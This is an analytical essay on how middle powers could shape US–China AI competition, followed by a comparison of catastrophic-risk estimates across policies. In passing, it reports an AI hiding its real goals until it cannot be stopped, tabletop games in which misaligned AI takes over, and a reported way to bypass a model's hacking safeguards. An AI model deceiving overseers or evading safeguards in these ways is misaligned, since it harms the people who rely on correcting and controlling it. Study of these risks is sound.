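Other states can delay AI development, set conditions on the sale of AI in their markets, and help enforce an agreement between the United States and China. So far they have mostly used their strongest source of influence, the chip supply chain, to support American policy. They haven't used it to limit what either leading country builds.

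Researchers call these states middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer, but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some say over how companies deploy their models. Such a jurisdiction can't regulate a model while a developer is creating it.

The case that only two states matter starts from the concentration of AI in the United States and China. Almost all frontier models come from American or Chinese companies. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers found about 75% of the computing power in the United States and 15% in China. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore considers it plausible to build a system of restraint around a US–China agreement, with each country bringing in its allies. This approach would become harder if more countries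 developed advanced AI, or if fewer states sided clearly with either leader.

The United States and China could sign an agreement by themselves, but they would struggle to verify it without help from the countries that supply advanced chips. Inspectors could register new chips reliably only at the factory, and most factories for advanced chips are in Taiwan.

### Power over the chip supply

The American companies that design AI chips depend on suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon, and TSMC makes the chips at its factories in Taiwan. South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Japanese companies make much of the other chip-making equipment and most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in printing the patterns.

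These countries could do real damage by refusing to sell. Suppose American companies received no new chips for a year. If their computing power would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold, in line with Epoch AI's recent figure for chip sales, their existing chips would give them 40% of the computing power they had planned to have by the end of the year. By the rough estimate that halving American computing power delays progress by three months, the embargo would set them back by about four months.

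That is at least half of the current American lead over China. Chinese chipmakers already work without ASML's best machines, so China would lose less. An embargo on the United States alone would therefore make the race closer, and in several formal models a closer race is more dangerous. An embargo on both countries would restrain them more evenly, though Huawei could keep making its weaker chips.

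The pressure would also fade. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) predicts that superpowers denied supplies by Taiwan, the Netherlands or South Korea would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. In a smaller dispute in 2019, Japan tightened export controls on three chip-making chemicals that South Korea needed, and South Korean companies kept producing while they looked for other suppliers. ASML's machines would be far harder to replace than a chemical, so withholding them could plausibly delay a superpower for years, but not stop it permanently.

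Suppliers depend on the United States too. ASML's machines contain American parts, and US export rules can apply to foreign products made with American technology. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld permission for ASML to ship its most advanced machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of other chipmaking equipment.

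### Regulating the European market

The European Union can influence AI development through regulation, even without making any of the technology itself. Its 2024 AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Developers of such models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

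Those duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than anything in the voluntary White House accord.

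It is unclear whether the Commission had used any of them by early December, since it does not have to publish a request for documents. A large fine by then would have been unusually fast. Under another EU law, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and took two years to fine it €120 million. The US government then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country. Enforcement against an American AI company could lead to similar retaliation.

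A safety test that Europe requires can protect people everywhere if the company sells the same model worldwide. But a company can keep a model out of Europe, and the EU AI Act has little power over a model used only for the company's own research. This second limit matters if the greatest danger comes from AI that speeds up AI development before any public release. Recalling an open-weight model would also do little, because people could keep using the copies they had downloaded.

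*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* summarizes an objection from Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy. He argues that middle powers' domestic rules could never do much to constrain frontier development, and that using them for this purpose is now counterproductive. He fears that pursuing technological independence will leave these states on a "permanent periphery". His objection is stronger for a small country that companies can easily ignore than for the EU, where a company that left would lose access to about 450 million people.

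### The suspension of June 2026

The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly it could cut off other countries' access to advanced AI. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all customers.

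As Anthropic understood it, the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The order made no exception for allies. British users lost access like everyone else, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before the launch.

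Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the export controls on these models the first known American use of such controls against a particular frontier model. Earlier controls had covered chips and the tools for making them. The Commerce Department eased some limits on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, as Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

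The damage was limited because Anthropic's other models stayed available. Americans lost the two models too, so the export controls were not a deliberate attempt to punish allies. *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that Fable 5 came back to general customers, but Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, came back only for vetted American organisations. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to partners approved by the US administration, at the government's request. A country that relies on American models to find flaws in its banks' software may therefore have to wait for permission while attackers look for the same flaws.

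### Two blocs

The United States and China are both organising other states around their own AI industries. In December 2025, the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that want secure supplies of chips, minerals, energy and data centres. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) began in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
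| Size in November 2026 | 26 signatories | 37 countries |
| Members include | Japan, South Korea, India, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, the EU | Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Vietnam |
| Main aim | Secure AI supply chains and reduce dependence on China | International cooperation and wider access to AI |
| Legal form | Political declarations | An intergovernmental organisation founded by an agreement |
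| Limits on advanced AI | None | None announced |

Pax Silica's members have promised each other very little. In the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, they say they will "endeavor to provide access" to AI technology for trusted partners. This might reassure an ally worried about another suspension, but it does not entitle that ally to access a model.

The newer San Francisco Declaration, which ten participants signed on 15 November 2026, aims to keep "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" from hostile control. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, which defines both terms. The declaration calls the protection of these technologies and infrastructure "a shared endeavor" and proposes working groups, but sets no penalties or deadlines. A footnote adds that for some participants "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence. The signatories are the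 United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands did not sign, despite its importance to chip-making.

One of the five proposed groups would work on security and resilience. According to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months. They might agree on ways to stop the theft of models, but restraint isn't the bloc's purpose. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads it, told the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that winning the AI race includes making American-led systems "the global default". According to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), 35 countries signed a related declaration in June, and Helberg said its message was that governments should not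 approach AI mainly through restriction.

WAICO's stated aims are broader. The Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists international cooperation, global governance, and AI development that is "beneficial, safe, and equitable", but mentions no duties for members. As a formal organisation with a headquarters, WAICO could later become a place to negotiate rules, but without the United States as a member, it couldn't limit the country with the strongest models.

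Joining one bloc hasn't stopped states from dealing with the other. Kazakhstan belongs to both blocs. Within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety, and Singapore's prime minister discussed cooperation on AI in healthcare and manufacturing, according to an editorial in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Pax Silica's members also can't quickly do without China, the dominant refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals.

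*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds that South Korea, Singapore and India all delay commitments, side with the United States on some issues and China on others, and look for norms that competing systems can share. Such states could help American and Chinese officials agree on definitions or testing methods. Because this role depends on good relations with both governments, they are unlikely to lead an embargo against either.

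### Betting on a winner

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* explores what happens if states fail to agree on preventing dangerous AI. Its main scenario assumes that AI takes over the key steps of AI research, and that the leading state then extends its advantage until it can defeat all the others. Superpowers in this scenario expect that outcome and race each other to develop AI.

The race can end in three ways: one superpower gains permanent dominance, a state that is behind starts a war to prevent that, or people lose control of AI and humanity dies out or permanently loses power. If progress levels off before AI can automate research, the future is harder to predict. Weaker AI might still undermine nuclear deterrence or be used to manipulate people on a huge scale. Middle powers would also lose influence if foreign companies automated much of their economies.

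In the racing scenario, a middle power may ally with one superpower and hope it wins, a strategy the study calls "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the superpower must build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a major war, and then respect its ally's independence when nothing forces it to. If each of these four conditions had a 70% chance (an invented figure) of being met once the earlier ones were, the strategy would succeed only 24% of the time.

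This bleak result depends on the assumption that better AI quickly gives a state overwhelming power. If Fearon is right about slow adoption and nuclear deterrence, middle powers have more time, and those with nuclear weapons keep some protection. According to the study, they probably could not use these weapons to stop a superpower's AI project, because the threshold for attack would be vague and they could not start with a small punishment. That is a good argument against threatening nuclear war over a training run, but it doesn't show that a superpower could safely invade a nuclear-armed state such as France.

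### Pressing for limits, or building together

The same researchers have proposed that middle powers form a coalition against superintelligence without waiting for the United States or China. Members would sign a binding agreement and accept inspection. They would restrict sales of AI hardware and software to non-members and refuse to import AI services from them. If a state crossed agreed limits on AI research, all members would respond together, first with export controls, then with sanctions, and finally with complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence.

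The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and at least 20% of its population. The EU and India together would meet both conditions. As the coalition grew, countries outside it would face greater disadvantages, and one superpower might join to isolate the other.

But a fifth of the world economy isn't enough to make the United States or China give up a technology their leaders think will decide the future. Sanctions would also hurt members' own economies, and some members depend on the sanctioned country for defence. The researchers accept that economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes it is close to winning, so the coalition would have to form early, when fear of superintelligence is likely to be weaker.

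Middle powers could instead build advanced AI themselves, which would give them an alternative if Washington withdrew access. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) argues for a joint effort. Its authors include Bengio and researchers from Europe, North America and Asia.

Other states face bigger obstacles than the price of training a single model. At roughly $30,000 per H100 chip, the 79,000 chips needed to complete a 10²⁷-operation training run in a year would cost about $2.4 billion, before buildings and power. A frontier developer also needs computing power for experiments and customers, and must repeat the effort for each new generation of models. The United States could also refuse to export the chips. A successful project would make its members less dependent on other countries, but it would add another competitor unless they agreed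 to stop development at a chosen level.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) considers cheaper options, including smaller, more efficient models. Those might be enough for hospitals or public offices, but they wouldn't give a country much influence over superintelligence.

### Bargaining for access

Forethought advises middle powers against trying to catch up in AI. It proposes instead that they help the United States beat China and demand access to frontier AI in return. The plan is aimed mainly at democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, which could host data centres, invest in AI companies and keep supplying chips. Countries with cheap energy or cold climates could also contribute.

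The demand needs a threat behind it, and Forethought argues that middle powers must be willing to sell chips and equipment to China instead. It admits this is far outside what politicians now consider acceptable. Taiwan could hardly make such a threat, because Beijing claims the island. Carrying out the threat would also strengthen a government that these democracies trust even less than the United States.

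Access might still be very valuable. Companies must combine AI with factories, workers, expertise and trusted brands to produce much of value, and most of these are outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price, much of the gain could go to their customers' countries. Forethought also suggests switches that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke the bargain, much like the mutual threat in *AI 2040*.

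As a further safeguard, middle powers could demand that the United States' superintelligence refuse to attack them. Forethought concedes that this would bind the United States only if Americans could never retrain or replace the system. Americans would have to permanently give AI military and political power, and other countries would find it very hard to check that they had.

This plan protects middle powers from American domination better than it protects anyone from losing control of AI. Middle powers would speed up the race by helping the United States win, although Forethought thinks that stronger middle powers could also press both leaders to slow down. Forethought acknowledges that more independent powers may make war and reckless competition more likely.

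### Would they act together?

All these plans assume that governments want to use their leverage. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht argues that middle powers don't understand how far and how fast AI is advancing, and so lack the political motivation to coordinate or strike useful bargains.

Their record in 2025 and 2026 mostly supports him. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's mild statement, and dozens of countries endorsed Helberg's message against restriction. But ignorance isn't the only explanation, because a government can understand the danger and still decide that defying Washington on its own would harm it more than it could achieve.

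Their interests also differ. Gulf states want to host data centres, many WAICO members want cheaper access to AI, and the EU wants companies to follow its rules. The UN vote of 117 to two for a scientific panel shows that most states will override American objections when they have little to lose. They would have far more to lose from an embargo, especially Taiwan and South Korea, which could do the most to stop the flow of chips but depend mainly on the United States for military protection.

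## How does each view change estimates of catastrophic risk?

An estimate of the total catastrophic risk from AI depends on how likely each catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and what governments will do. Two people who agree about the size of America's lead and how well compliance with an AI agreement can be verified can still reach different totals. They may disagree about whether a permanent dictatorship would be almost as bad as extinction or much less bad, or one may assume a race while the other assumes a treaty.

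### Four risks under four policies

The table compares four policies with the situation in 2026, in which companies compete and the US government mostly leaves them alone. "Lead, then slow down" is the policy that the safety-margin argument supports, and deterrence means the threat of sabotage in MAIM.

| Risk | Race to win | Lead, then slow down | Deterrence | Verified agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
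| Loss of control | Up: developers have less time for safety work | Down a little: the lead buys some months | Down, if the threat slows development | Down most: researchers get years |
| Misuse by small groups | Down, if the government guards the best models | Down, for the same reason, and defenders get some extra time | Down, if states stop dangerous projects and guard the rest | Down, if the limits cover open release too |
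| Great-power war | Up: a rival may attack before it loses | Up, but less if the slowdown reassures rivals | Up: sabotage can escalate | Down while the agreement holds, up if it collapses |
| Lasting domination | Down for a rival, up for the leader | The same, with more time for courts and voters to act | Down: any state that seeks sole control risks attack | Down for the leader, up for a rival that cheats |

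The first row depends mostly on how long alignment takes. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that a few months would probably not be enough. An AI that understood its situation could hide its real goals until people could no longer stop it, so tests might miss the worst failures. Developers might also have to abandon training runs and start again several times before reaching superintelligence. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment by themselves in ten years, though he thinks a huge number of trustworthy AI researchers might do it in a few years. If three months were enough, a leading state could remove most of this risk without a treaty.

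Misuse is the one risk that a race to win might clearly reduce. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect a single government project to limit the spread of dangerous models better than competing companies would. They also point out that deterrence would be difficult, because security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for a rival state to watch the work and sabotage it.

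The risk of war depends on what rivals think the leading state wants. In 2024 Amodei hoped that democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman argue that such statements give China and Russia a clear reason to fear for their security. An American slowdown would not remove that fear if the United States still meant to win afterwards.

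People disagree most about how an agreement would affect the risk of domination. Barnett and Scher, who favour a worldwide halt, admit that central control of computing power could help an authoritarian government. Kokotajlo thinks a slowdown would make dictatorship less likely, even setting aside the risk of losing control of AI. He argues that a six-month lead is too short for a takeover unless AI is rapidly improving itself, and that publishing research, as *AI 2040* proposes, would expose secret loyalties. MIRI's draft treaty restricts research, so the second argument does not apply to it.

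### Estimates for particular policies

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, rate the risks in four scenarios. In Light-Touch, private companies keep developing AI with little government interference. In the US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and gain control over AI worldwide. Threat of Sabotage resembles MAIM. In Off Switch and Halt, states build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere and later use them.

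| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting domination or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

Two people could accept all these ratings and still disagree about whether the government should take over AI development. Moving from Light-Touch to a National Project reduces the risk of misuse but increases the risks of war and domination. Someone would support the move if they worry most about terrorists with biological weapons, and oppose it if they worry most about nuclear war.

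Other comparisons don't depend on how someone weighs the four risks. On each risk, Barnett and Scher rate Threat of Sabotage at least as safe as the National Project, and they rate the halt at least as safe as every other option. Someone who supports an American race must therefore reject some of these ratings.

The ratings follow from assumptions that Barnett and Scher list. They assume that alignment is hard and that nobody wins a race to superintelligence. They think the result would be about equally bad whether China or the United States got there first, because neither could control what it built. Most people who favour American leadership would disagree, since they think it matters a great deal who wins. Barnett and Scher also assume that defences against AI-designed biological weapons will often fail. If good defences turned out to be cheap, Light-Touch would look much safer.

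The low risk ratings for the halt seem to describe a halt that works, although Barnett and Scher concede that it would be difficult to implement. They examine the National Project more harshly, listing seven ways it could fail, from losing its lead to a seizure of power at home. If it had a 90% chance of avoiding each one (an invented figure), it would have only a 48% chance of avoiding all seven. But a halt also requires states to agree to it and find secret projects, and successive governments to keep it going, perhaps for decades. And not every failure of the National Project would be a catastrophe. For example, it could fail because of hardware limits without harming anyone.

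Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues. Even if governments adopt Plan A, the US–China slowdown described in *AI 2040*, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He and his colleagues think there is a 5 to 20% chance that Plan A, or something like it, will happen.

Readers need to know which policy a risk estimate assumes. Suppose that Plan A, with its 15% risk of catastrophe, has a 10% chance of happening and, as a simplification, that every other policy carries a 50% risk. The overall risk is then 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 50%, or 46.5%. Someone who heard only that figure would think the risk was high, but would not learn that Plan A could cut it by more than two-thirds.

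The 15% is a personal judgement from someone who recommends the plan. His group has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In about ten of them, the United States and China had already informally agreed to something like Plan A, and these games went much better on average. In most of the others, superintelligence arrived after about a year of game time and could easily have taken over. The person playing the AI decided whether it was aligned, and that determined whether it took over, so the games can't show how likely misalignment is.

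The games are more useful for finding out how an agreement might fail. In roughly two of them, players restricted computing power without making research transparent. Researchers made little progress on alignment before a new American administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI then took over. In another game, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi.

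A failed agreement could leave the world in more danger than before. Kokotajlo warns that if companies kept building data centres while the agreement lasted, a new race might begin with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as the old one, and AI would advance faster. Plan A's mutual threat to destroy data centres is meant to prevent this.

### What expert surveys can and cannot show

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,700 AI researchers in 2023. Roussel and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk, based loosely on such surveys. Scher and colleagues quote Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" and Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of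 human civilisation.

These estimates can't settle whether the United States should race or negotiate, because respondents were not asked to assume any particular policy. Suppose two researchers both answer 10%. One thinks the risk is 10% whatever governments do. The other thinks it is 2% under a verified agreement and 18% in a race, and considers the two equally likely. Only the second researcher thinks an agreement would reduce the risk, but their survey answers are the same.

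Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Governments already require strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for instance in the nuclear industry. This is a good argument for treating AI as an emergency, and it would still matter if the surveys overstated the danger tenfold. But a supporter of American leadership can accept it and conclude that the most careful state must build superintelligence first. Supporters of a treaty also have to show how much of the risk it would remove. AI researchers may be poor judges of that, because it depends partly on Chinese politics and nuclear deterrence.

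### Rivalry as a risk factor

Rivalry between great powers can make AI more dangerous even if it never leads to war. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "risk factor" for something that makes catastrophes more likely without necessarily being one itself. Smoking is a risk factor in medicine because it raises the chance of several diseases. One can estimate how much a risk factor contributes by taking the total risk today and subtracting what the total would be if the factor were as small as possible.

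The following figures are invented. Adding them gives only an approximate total, since one catastrophe can lead to another.

| Catastrophe | Chance with little rivalry | Chance with intense rivalry | Why rivalry raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 6% | 10% | Developers hurry |
| Misuse | 2% | 3% | States share fewer warnings about terrorists and dangerous models |
| War | 1% | 3% | States fear a surprise attack or a decisive defeat |
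| Total | 9% | 16% | |

Rivalry adds seven percentage points here, but only two of them come from war, so an analyst who counted rivalry only as a cause of war would miss most of its effect. Barnett and Scher similarly treat racing as a factor that worsens several risks at once, along with the spread of powerful AI to more people and the invention of weapons for which the world is unprepared. They list better security, alignment research and the ability to halt development among the factors that reduce the risks.

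People who rank the catastrophes differently can still agree to reduce a risk factor that contributes to more than one of them. Hostility between the United States and China, for example, raises the risk of both nuclear war and loss of control. Supporters of American leadership can answer that a decisive American victory would end the rivalry for good, but even then the world would first have to survive the last and most dangerous stage of the race.

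### A break-even test

A simple test brings these judgements together. Compared with a race, an agreement lowers total risk if

L + W > r × b

where:

- L is the fall in the chance of loss of control;
- W is the fall in the chance of great-power war;
- r is the added chance that a rival cheats and comes to dominate the world;
- b is how bad that domination would be, on a scale where 0 is harmless and 1 is as bad as extinction.

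The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agreement would cut the chance of loss of control by four percentage points and the chance of war by one. To estimate r, suppose there is a 40% chance that the rival cheats, a 60% chance that inspectors miss it, and a 50% chance that the secret project then brings dominance. Together these give the rival a 12% chance of dominating by cheating. If it would have had a 4% chance of dominating by winning an open race, the agreement adds eight percentage points to the chance that it dominates. Suppose also that domination would be half as bad as extinction. Each row below changes only one of these beliefs.

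| Belief that changes | L + W | r × b | Does the agreement lower total risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Domination is 0.7 times as bad as extinction | 5 | 5.6 | No |
| The agreement cuts loss of control by 2.5 points | 3.5 | 4 | No |
| Inspectors miss 40% of cheating, so r is 4 | 5 | 2 | Yes |

With the original numbers, the agreement is the better choice only if b is below 0.625. Someone who thinks even the worst regimes eventually fall might put b at 0.2 and support the agreement, while someone who expects AI to make a dictatorship permanent might put it at 0.9 and oppose the agreement, even if the two share every other assumption.

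The test counts a great-power war as if it were as bad as extinction. If such a war were only a tenth as bad, the gain from the agreement would fall from 5 to 4.1, and the agreement would barely pass.

If nobody can win a race, as Barnett and Scher believe, a cheating rival would lose control of its superintelligence and dominate no one, so r would be close to zero. A secret project could still cause the catastrophe that the agreement was meant to prevent, so L would be smaller. But any agreement that still reduced the overall chance of loss of control would pass the test unless it made war more likely.

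An agreement's value also depends on the alternative. Suppose the United States could use its lead to slow down, and that doing so would cut the chance of loss of control by three points without an agreement. The agreement would then cut that chance by only one more point and the chance of war by one, against a downside of four points. It would be better than racing but worse than a unilateral slowdown. Two people can therefore disagree about a treaty simply because one compares it with an all-out race and the other with a careful American lead.

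The test also leaves out the danger that the leading state, or a few people inside it, will dominate the world. Suppose the agreement would cut the chance of this by three points. If American domination were as bad as a rival's, the benefit would be 5 + 3b and the harm 8b, so the agreement would pass for any b below 1. Supporters of American leadership would object that American domination would be less bad. If it were half as bad, the agreement would pass for any b below about 0.77, still above the original limit of 0.625. Fear of dictatorship therefore counts against an agreement only to the extent that the danger comes from the rival.

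### Are such numbers too soft to guide policy?

One objection is that nobody can measure any of these quantities. There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a failure rate, and an analyst who already wants a treaty can pick numbers that favour one. Roussel and colleagues themselves caution that the surveys behind their 15% figure are subject to significant uncertainty. In the example above, reasonable people might put L from 1 to 10 points, r from 2 to 15, and b from 0.2 to 1. With W still at 1, the gain could range from 2 to 11 and the cost from 0.4 to 15, so the test would be inconclusive.

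The usual reply is that governments have to make these judgements anyway. A president who rejects a treaty because he expects China to cheat is already assuming that r × b is larger than L + W. Writing this down lets his advisers see whether they disagree about China's intentions, the quality of inspection, or how bad dictatorship would be. Evidence can help with the first two, but the third is partly a question of values.

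Barnett and Scher rate risks as low, mid or high. These ratings avoid false precision, but readers can't tell from them whether Threat of Sabotage is safer overall than Light-Touch. Threat of Sabotage is rated lower for misuse and loss of control but higher for war, so readers still have to decide how much each difference matters.

The objection is a good reason not to sign or reject a treaty over a one-point difference like the one in the example. It is weaker against conclusions that hold across the whole range of estimates. For instance, if inspectors get better at catching cheats, r falls whatever the values of L, W and b. A government that expects to reject an agreement today could therefore still have reason to fund research on verification, in case its estimate of L, W or b changes.
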